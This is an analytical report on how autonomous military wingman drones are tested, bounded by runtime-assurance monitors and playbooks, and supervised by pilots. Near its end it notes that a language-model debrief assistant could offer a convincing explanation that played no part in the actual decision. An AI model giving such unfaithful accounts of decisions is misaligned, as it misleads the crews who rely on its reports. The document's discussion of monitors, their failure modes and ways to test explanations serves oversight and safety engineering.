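Suppose a wingman has completed *n* sorties without a failure. If each sortie independently has probability *p* of failure, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance of completing all *n* sorties without a failure would be below 5 per cent.

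For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Clean sorties | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| **10** | 26% |
| **60** | 4.9% |
| **300** | 1.0% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |

Sixty clean sorties are therefore compatible with a wingman that fails on nearly one sortie in 20. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record alone cannot establish that. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean sorties, or more than a year of flying eight sorties every day. If one sortie fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

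Tests of group behaviour provide even fewer trials. If four wingmen fly 15 missions together, they complete 60 aircraft sorties, but the group has had only 15 trials. Fifteen missions without a failure give an upper bound of 18 per cent on the group's failure rate. An accurate report that a fleet has flown 60 sorties without incident could therefore provide little evidence of how well the aircraft work together.

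Exercises are much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. If a group misbehaves on 10 per cent of missions, observers have an 88 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in 20 missions. If it misbehaves on 1 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent. A single properly recorded sighting proves that a behaviour can happen, but no number of missions without it can prove that it never will.

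Testers can learn more from the same flights by recording measurements instead of passes and failures. Suppose two wingmen must stay at least 150 metres apart. In 60 flights, their closest approach averages 300 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The limit is 7.5 standard deviations below the average, which is far more reassuring than 60 passes alone. But this holds only if future flights resemble the recorded ones. If the pair later flies with a teammate that has a different spacing rule, the old average may be useless for predicting how close the aircraft will come.

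Measuring a group's benefits is at least as demanding. To calculate the synergy of two aircraft, testers need three sets of missions, one with the pair and one with each aircraft alone. With ten missions in each set, the margin of error on the synergy could be as large as 54 percentage points, and with 100 it could still be 17. An exercise with a few missions might show that a mixed team can succeed, but it could not show how much the mixture helped unless the effect was very large.

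### Why exercise sorties count for less

The rule of three assumes that each sortie is an independent trial of the same system. Exercise sorties rarely are, because those flown on one day have the same weather, mission plan, simulated enemy and radio conditions. If the first goes well, the others probably will too.

Suppose 60 sorties are flown over six days, ten a day. In the extreme case, all ten sorties on a day must turn out alike, so the exercise provides only six independent trials and the upper bound is 39 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. The effective number of trials will usually lie between six and 60. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sorties per day and *r* is the correlation between sorties on the same day. With ten sorties a day and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 60 sorties are then equivalent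 to about 21 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 13 per cent. This correction is rough, and a few days of flying are not enough to measure the correlation well.

The sorties may not all test the same system. If developers install new mission autonomy every night, as the Air Force hopes to do, each of the six versions has flown only ten sorties. Some evidence usually carries over from one version to the next, but if none did, the upper bound for the latest version would be 26 per cent. Pilots also adapt. A commander who learns on Monday that a wingman turns too widely will allow for it on Tuesday, so fewer problems may appear even if the software is the same.

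An exercise also has its own mix of routine and unusual cases, so its overall failure rate may not apply to the next exercise. Varying the sorties is still useful, because 20 missions in different settings are more likely to uncover an unexpected interaction than 20 repeats of one mission. But this variety gives a less precise failure rate for any particular setting, so planners have to decide whether they mainly want to discover problems or measure how often known ones occur.

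### What exercises leave out

Safety rules remove some of the situations in which aircraft are most likely to affect each other. If wingmen from different vendors have separate altitude blocks, an exercise without incidents shows that the blocks worked, but not what would have happened if the wingmen had shared one. Any participant can also stop the action when something looks dangerous. Stopping is the right decision, but testers must not count a stopped mission as a success. They should record what the aircraft was doing and use a simulator to investigate what it would probably have done next.

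The risk of a crash also limits how the aircraft can travel to an exercise. Trevithick and Altman explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft can fly, even military ones, and that crewed chase planes almost certainly accompanied the CCAs to Florida. These precautions make the flights possible, but wingmen in a war would fly without chase planes.

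The simulated enemy follows rules as well. The crews who play it have to give the other side useful training, so they may fly an agreed tactic or hold back. A real enemy would look for a weakness in the wingmen and exploit it repeatedly. An exercise could come closer to this if the opposing crews studied the wingmen's recorded flights for a few days and then chose their own tactics.

Exercises also leave out parts of the electronic battle. Jamming satellite navigation or radio over a wide area could affect airliners and other civilian users, and air forces reserve some radar and jamming techniques for wartime because a foreign ship or satellite might record them. The wingmen may therefore not be exposed to the heaviest interference until a war begins, even though heavy interference can make a stable formation unstable. A closed simulator avoids both problems, which is another reason live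 exercises cannot replace simulation.

Large exercises allow little repetition because they are expensive and most participants come for their own training or tests. If a strange manoeuvre appears on the third day, planners cannot easily recreate the same mix of 50 aircraft, weather and enemy moves to see whether it happens again. If it happens only once, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was an interaction between aircraft, an undetected fault or a mistaken command.

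Finally, outsiders see only what the organisers publish. An Air Force spokesperson declined to give further details even of the CCAs' journey to Emerald Flag, citing operational security. Such secrecy is reasonable, since a list of situations that a wingman handles badly would be very useful to an enemy. But selective publication can mislead even when every announcement is true. Suppose an air force holds ten exercises, sees troubling behaviour in three, and announces results only from the other seven. A reader who applied the rule of three to those seven would get an unreliable result, because the air force had left out the failures. The air force sees the results of all ten exercises, so it may know much more about its wingmen than the public record suggests.

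### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has since 2012 called for realistic testing that includes an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. It also requires testers to check that critical safety features still work after any change to a system that has passed its first operational tests.

Testers cannot list unanticipated behaviours in advance, so to meet the requirement they have to vary the conditions, record enough data to notice when an aircraft does something odd, and find out why. The directive does not set how many trials they need or how rare an unwanted behaviour must be. It also applies to individual weapon systems, so the officials who approve one vendor's wingman may never see it fly with another's.

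The Pentagon has since issued more detailed guidance. A manual of December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which typical users try the equipment under realistic conditions. The developmental testing guidebook of February 2025 covers the earlier stage, when engineers find out what a system can do and correct its faults. This division suits wingmen quite well, as long as testers evaluate them as a group at both stages. If developers wait until operational testing to combine different vendors' software, they may discover a mismatch when it is expensive to correct.

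*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines how the Pentagon develops weapons. The July report does not assess the CCA programme separately, so its findings, though discouraging, bear on the aircraft only indirectly. Of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and early fielding between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies. Few programmes told GAO that they were testing a complete physical prototype in an operational environment while linking it to a digital model of the system. Such a link would be especially useful for wingmen, because engineers could compare each surprise in flight with the model's predictions.

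The Air Force ordered both CCA airframes into production in June 2026, about six months before either type left for its first large force exercise. This is less risky than the timing may suggest, because developers can keep changing the mission autonomy, which is separate from the airframes, and more aircraft will allow more group flights. But if an exercise reveals a problem that new software cannot solve, such as radios that interfere with each other, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought.

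Responsibility for the group is harder to arrange. GAO observes that the Pentagon manages its weapons investments programme by programme and treats the portfolio as the sum of those programmes. A group of wingmen can perform much better or worse than such a sum. In a November 2025 strategy, the Pentagon acknowledged that its fast route was not designed for systems of systems. It proposed to look into a new route for building and testing whole "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Under that new route, a sensing aircraft, a jamming aircraft and a weapons carrier could face their first important test together.

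## How can commanders limit and judge surprising behaviour?

Some surprises will first appear on real missions, however well an air force tests its wingmen. Engineers and planners can limit in advance how much harm a surprise could do. Within those limits, a pilot has to judge, while flying a fighter, whether an odd manoeuvre is clever or dangerous.

### Assigned airspace

Altitude blocks are the simplest limit. Aircraft in different blocks cannot collide as long as each stays in its own block, whatever tactics their software selects. Crews elsewhere in the package can rely on this without understanding the software.

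Blocks prevent only collisions, however. A jamming aircraft can stay in its block and still blind a friendly radar 30 kilometres away, and two wingmen in separate blocks can waste missiles on the same target. Blocks also take up a lot of sky. Four wingmen with 2,000-foot blocks and 1,000-foot gaps need 11,000 feet, and none can dive out of its block to escape a missile without breaking the rule that protects the others. A single shared block would take less room, but the wingmen would have to avoid one another.

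Flying close to crewed aircraft is harder still. In the spring of 2025, Colonel Derek Brannon of the US Marine Corps said the service still had a lot to learn about simply flying such a drone next to an F-35 and "not hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025) adds that most work on automatic avoidance concerned controlled airspace, where aircraft manoeuvre much less than in combat. Both CCA types have since flown beside F-35s in tests, but combat would be much more demanding.

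### Flight autonomy and fixed playbooks

Flight autonomy still blocks unsafe manoeuvres after developers replace the tactical software overnight. But it doesn't block bad tactics, so it would allow an order to fly straight and level towards a missile battery. And if engineers limit the wingman to gentler turns than its airframe could survive, it may fail to dodge a missile that a harder turn would have escaped.

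A playbook restricts which tactics a group can use. Between December 2020 and May 2021, the US Air Force tried this with bombs in its Golden Horde programme. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its partners fitted Small Diameter Bombs with radios, seekers that could detect GPS jammers, and processors loaded with "plays". A play is an established behaviour that a group of weapons can switch on or off when certain conditions hold. The bombs could use only approved plays and had to obey rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand.

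In the first test, an F-16 dropped two bombs, which established communication with each other and detected a jammer. The planner's rules did not rank the jammer as a top target, so the bombs identified the two targets that ranked highest. But the bombs carried the wrong software, and the new guidance commands never reached their navigation systems. Both bombs hit a fail-safe point chosen for such cases. The list of approved plays could not prevent this failure, but the fail-safe point kept it from becoming dangerous.

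A test with four bombs followed in February. In May, two F-16s dropped six over White Sands in New Mexico. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*, the bombs used their onboard playbook and struck every planned target. They also accepted a new target from a ground station, and two of them made a synchronised attack on a single location, as AFRL (2021) reported. The laboratory had said from the start that it did not intend to field the technology on this bomb but planned to develop it further for other weapons. The three tests showed that the method can work, but twelve bombs are too few to estimate how often it would.

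Playbooks also make a group easier to analyse. If four wingmen each choose among ten behaviours, there are 10,000 possible combinations. If the whole group follows one of ten plays, there are only ten to study, although each will unfold differently against a different enemy. That advantage disappears if inconsistent information leads half the wingmen to start one play while the rest start another. A playbook also rules out any tactic its writers didn't think of, and an enemy who has seen the plays often enough may learn to recognise them.

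### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance leaves the complex software free to choose until a safety limit is about to be crossed. A simple, verified monitor then takes over. The standard design, called Simplex, repeats these steps many times during a flight:

1. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks that nobody can fully verify, proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the aircraft could leave its safe region before the next check.
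3. If it could not, the command goes through.
4. If it could, a simpler backup controller flies the aircraft back to safety.

Aircraft already use this idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops fighters from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

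The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a wingman flies at 250 metres per second inside a square with 20-kilometre sides, and its backup is a turn with a radius of 2,500 metres. The monitor checks twice a second, so the wingman covers 125 metres between checks. If it is heading straight for an edge, the monitor must switch to the backup as soon as the edge is less than 2,625 metres away, because by the next check there might not be room to turn.

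A crude monitor that ignored the wingman's direction would have to switch whenever any edge was that close. The advanced controller would fly the wingman only in the central 54 per cent of the square. A monitor that took direction into account would let the wingman patrol along an edge, but engineers would have more to verify.

The guarantee in this design does not depend on the advanced controller, so developers can retrain the tactical software every night without redoing the safety proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such enforcement as a practical complement to testing and proof while complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible.

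The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. A wingman whose position estimate has drifted by 3 kilometres could cross the edge before the monitor reacted. The monitor also enforces only the limits somebody has specified, and it may interrupt at a bad moment. If it turns a jamming aircraft away from a boundary during an attack, the teammates behind it lose their protection.

The backup can itself be too complex to verify beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks made during operation can replace this verification. The system always keeps a safe escape path ready. It accepts a new command only if a safe path would still exist afterwards, and otherwise follows the last path that passed the check. In their simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural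 networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### When sound limits conflict

Limits that work for a single aircraft can be impossible for a group to obey. Suppose wingmen have to fly side by side through a corridor 1,000 metres wide, and each must stay at least 100 metres from the corridor's edges and 500 metres from any other aircraft. The edge limit leaves 800 metres of usable width, which is enough for one or two wingmen, but three would need at least 1,000 metres between the outer two.

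The wingmen's next move depends on which limit has priority. If separation has priority, the outer aircraft end up on the very edges of the corridor. If the edge rule does, the wingmen fly too close together. If neither does, the outer aircraft may swing back and forth as one monitor sends them outwards and another sends them back. The drone boat off California had a similar conflict, because its rule was to stay 80 metres from other objects but the tow rope was shorter than that. The wingmen could solve the problem by flying in single file, but only if someone has given them that option.

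Backups can also conflict. Two wingmen might approach head-on at the same height, each with a backup that makes it climb. Engineers may have verified that the climb avoids any aircraft that holds its course, but if both backups start at once, the wingmen climb together and remain on a collision course. Airliners avoid this because their collision avoidance systems exchange signals, so that one climbs while the other descends.

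*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a more general remedy. It combines runtime assurance with contracts like those used in compositional verification, so each part can run unverified software without breaking the guarantees that protect the whole system. For CCAs, someone would have to write contracts that suit every vendor's software, and the government's common standard would be a natural place to put them.

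### Behaviour envelopes

Limits on position and speed cannot show whether a group used its missiles sensibly. *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios* (Phillips, Jones and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to score this kind of behaviour. A behaviour envelope describes a situation and what should happen in it, then grades how closely the actual behaviour matched. The grade is a matter of degree because a hard decision may have no correct answer.

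In their invented example, three aircraft are to destroy three missile sites while a fourth attacks a ground target. After the first three have committed to their attacks, three enemy fighters appear that were not in the briefing. The first three destroy their sites and go home as planned, leaving the fourth alone against a superior force. It can retreat or be shot down, and the mission fails either way, although everyone followed the prescribed tactics.

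Phillips and colleagues add an envelope for the group, because scoring each pilot separately would not explain this failure. It compares how the aircraft were assigned to targets at each moment with the best possible assignment, and measures how much too early the group used up its weapons. Evaluators need to apply this with care, because an assignment that was sensible given what the crews knew can look poor afterwards.

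Envelopes measure behaviour but do not prevent it, so they guarantee nothing during a flight. They reduce flexibility very little, because an unusual tactic can still earn a high grade. Building them mostly takes time from experts, who have to choose the situations and set the scores. The experts can start with a few important situations, because an envelope does not have to be complete to be useful. Phillips and colleagues leave building a library of envelopes to future work.

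### How many wingmen can one pilot supervise?

Limits reduce what a pilot has to watch, but somebody still has to assign tasks, authorise weapons and notice problems. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is still unclear how many CCAs one person will manage. Past proposals ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

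A rough calculation shows how both figures could be reasonable. Suppose each wingman needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes. A pilot with nothing else to do could look after eight, but one who spends 60 per cent of the time flying the fighter and looking for enemies could look after only three.

Even three wingmen may be too many for one pilot in an ambush, when all of them could need a decision at once. If the pilot takes 15 seconds over each decision, the last of three wingmen waits 30 seconds before the pilot turns to it, and the last of eight waits 105. At 250 metres per second, a wingman covers about 26 kilometres in 105 seconds.

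Experiments also show that the number of drones one person can handle depends on the job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, an experienced operator could efficiently monitor the condition of up to 15 drones, but could control the missions and sensors of only about three. Participants in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones relatively manageable and more than six challenging. The researchers attributed the difficulty more to the growing number of interactions between drones than to monitoring each one. The number of possible pairs rises from three with three drones to 15 with six.

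These operators worked at ground stations, so a fighter pilot in combat would probably manage fewer drones of the same kind, though better mission autonomy could raise the number. Grouping the drones into teams also helped, because participants could direct a team without managing each member. A CCA pilot gets the same benefit by calling a play for four aircraft.

Some information needs a human check before anyone acts on it, which causes delays. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, warns that these delays will grow as teams get larger. It recommends working out beforehand which members depend on which others, and monitoring the points where one failure would spread. For example, if three wingmen communicate through a fourth, a pilot with little time should watch the fourth.

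### Clever act or fault?

Search describes surprising machine behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". To a fighter pilot, such behaviour can look exactly like a fault. Suppose a wingman 4 kilometres away turns across the fighter's path. It may have detected a missile that the fighter's sensors missed, or it may have misread a boundary. If the two aircraft are closing at 400 metres per second, the pilot has ten seconds to notice the turn, find out the reason and send a command. The wingman's sensor data might show the reason, but reading it would take most of that time.

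Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe what can happen when people lack time to understand a machine. In their invented example, an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, and software recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller. If the controller repeatedly cannot understand the recommendations in time, he or she may trust them too little and begin to ignore even good ones, or trust them too much and accept even bad ones without understanding them.

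A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier. Larwood and colleagues suggest training people to judge how far to trust the software, and watching for operators who accept or reject its advice unusually often.

Experience can give people good reasons to trust a machine. In the panel transcribed by the Air & Space Forces Association, Cropsey described drivers who ignore a navigation app's advice, run into a delay the app had allowed for, and start following the app after 10 or 15 such experiences. But 10 or 15 good experiences with a wingman would prove little about rare faults, especially in a new setting.

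A single alarming turn can lead a pilot to stop using a wingman that is usually right. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue from a case study in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* that trust can also rise and fall during a flight. The level of trust people require changes too. Cropsey recommends starting with narrow decisions, so that people can still tell whether the machine's answer makes sense given its inputs.

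### A manual for surprises

Search argues that the Air Force should also teach operators to expect surprises. Aircrews have traditionally treated unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, and older aircraft that lose contact with their operators follow a fixed set of approved actions. The Air Force has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, but according to Search, no guidance yet teaches operators to tell whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

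The proposed manual would cover how to supervise agents, whatever aircraft they fly. It would classify tasks by how difficult they are for the agent and state the risk of each as a probability, using simulations to measure how reliable the agent is at different tasks. It would also compare sensor data from a live mission with the training data. A task would count as harder when the operator had little time to give commands.

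One shared manual would also be quicker to change. Under current procedures, if part of a patrol area closed and an agent started cutting the corner, someone would have to change an Air Force-wide publication or that aircraft's own manual, or the problem would go unfixed. With a shared manual, units could describe the behaviour in common terms and pass the correction to every fleet. Search rejects a vague instruction to "expect the unexpected", and argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such detailed guidance.

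A pilot deciding whether to stop a surprising turn needs to consider the possible gain and harm as well as the probability of a fault. Suppose 5 per cent of surprising turns of a certain kind are faults. A sound turn gains 3 points, and a fault near other aircraft loses 100. Letting the turn continue gains 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points on average and loses 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the pilot should stop it, although it is probably sound. If no other aircraft is near and a fault loses only 10 points, the average loss falls to 0.5 and the pilot should let the turn continue.

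No pilot could do this calculation in ten seconds. Whoever writes the manual would have to do it beforehand and turn the result into a simple rule, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft. In the crowded case, letting the turn continue is the better choice only if fewer than about 3 per cent of such turns are faults. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need to see about 100 such turns without a fault. They could run that many in a simulator, but its fault rate may not match the one in flight.

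### What other crews need to predict

Other officers put predictability first, because crews throughout a large strike package have to trust the CCAs. The panel Cantwell described expected that trust to come from "sets and reps", in which pilots repeatedly watch the software do the right thing in different scenarios. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall also sees simulations and exercises as the key to trust.

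Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter tactics instructor, says in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that a pilot's wings show the wearer has completed standard training and will behave predictably. He says autonomous wingmen should earn the same trust by being "repeatable, consistent", and that some of the practice has to take place in live flight.

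This view exposes a weakness in Search's proposal. A commander who has read the manual may judge a surprising turn correctly, but the crew of a nearby tanker has not read it and cannot command the wingman or see its data. The tanker crew still shares the danger if the turn is a fault, even though the strike group gets most of the benefit if it is clever.

Insisting on predictability also has drawbacks. Repetition justifies trust only in conditions like those pilots have practised, and an enemy can learn from a wingman that always does the same thing. Search argues that if the Air Force refuses to let CCAs improvise, it might as well buy more remote-controlled drones or missiles. Human pilots' training standardises how they keep formation, use the radio and avoid one another, but leaves them to decide how to outmanoeuvre an opponent.

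Predictable limits with free choice inside them would give both sides most of what they want. The tanker crew needs to know where the wingman may fly, when it may jam and in which directions it may shoot, but not which way it will turn inside its block. Limits also reduce the harm a surprise can do. If keeping other aircraft out of the block cuts the harm from a fault from 100 points to 10, the commander can allow the same 5 per cent risk that was unacceptable before.

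However, the limits must cover everything that other crews depend on, including radio frequencies and places in the queue for a tanker. They also have to change during a mission, and a wingman that misses the message closing a corner of its block will keep to the old boundary. A wingman may also have good reason to leave its block, for example to escape a missile. Planners could reserve an empty layer of airspace below the block for this, but other aircraft could not then use it.

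Limits help least inside the commander's own group, where the wingmen have to affect each other to cooperate. The pilot in charge of them therefore still needs something like Search's manual, even if good limits protect the rest of the package.

### Debriefs that explain why

After a flight, crews have time to judge whether a surprise was clever, and they can use the answer to improve the limits or the manual. During early demonstrations, software engineers searched through code and results to explain what the mission autonomy had done. Aerospace America reported that Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, told a panel this would not work in a pilots' debrief. Jensen would like to ask a language model what the autonomy did at a certain time and place, and why.

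MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes an AI assistant that the laboratory and Jensen's unit are working to integrate into CCA debriefs. A language model could save crews hours of searching, but it could also explain a decision with a convincing reason that played no part in it. This risk is greater when a neural network made the decision, because its choice may not correspond to any reason that people would put into words.

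Engineers can test some explanations by experiment. If the assistant attributes a left turn to a radar warning, they can delete the warning from the recorded data and run the same software again. If the wingman still turns left, the warning was not necessary for the turn, and the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If it flies straight on, the result supports the explanation. The rerun requires the exact software version that flew, a complete record of its inputs, and any random numbers it used.

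Explaining each aircraft's actions separately may still not account for what the group did. In the example from Phillips and colleagues, there could have been good reasons for what each of the four aircraft did, and the mission would still have failed. Debriefers therefore need to combine the recordings from every aircraft on one timeline. If two clocks differ by even one second, a wingman's reaction could appear to come before the manoeuvre that caused it.
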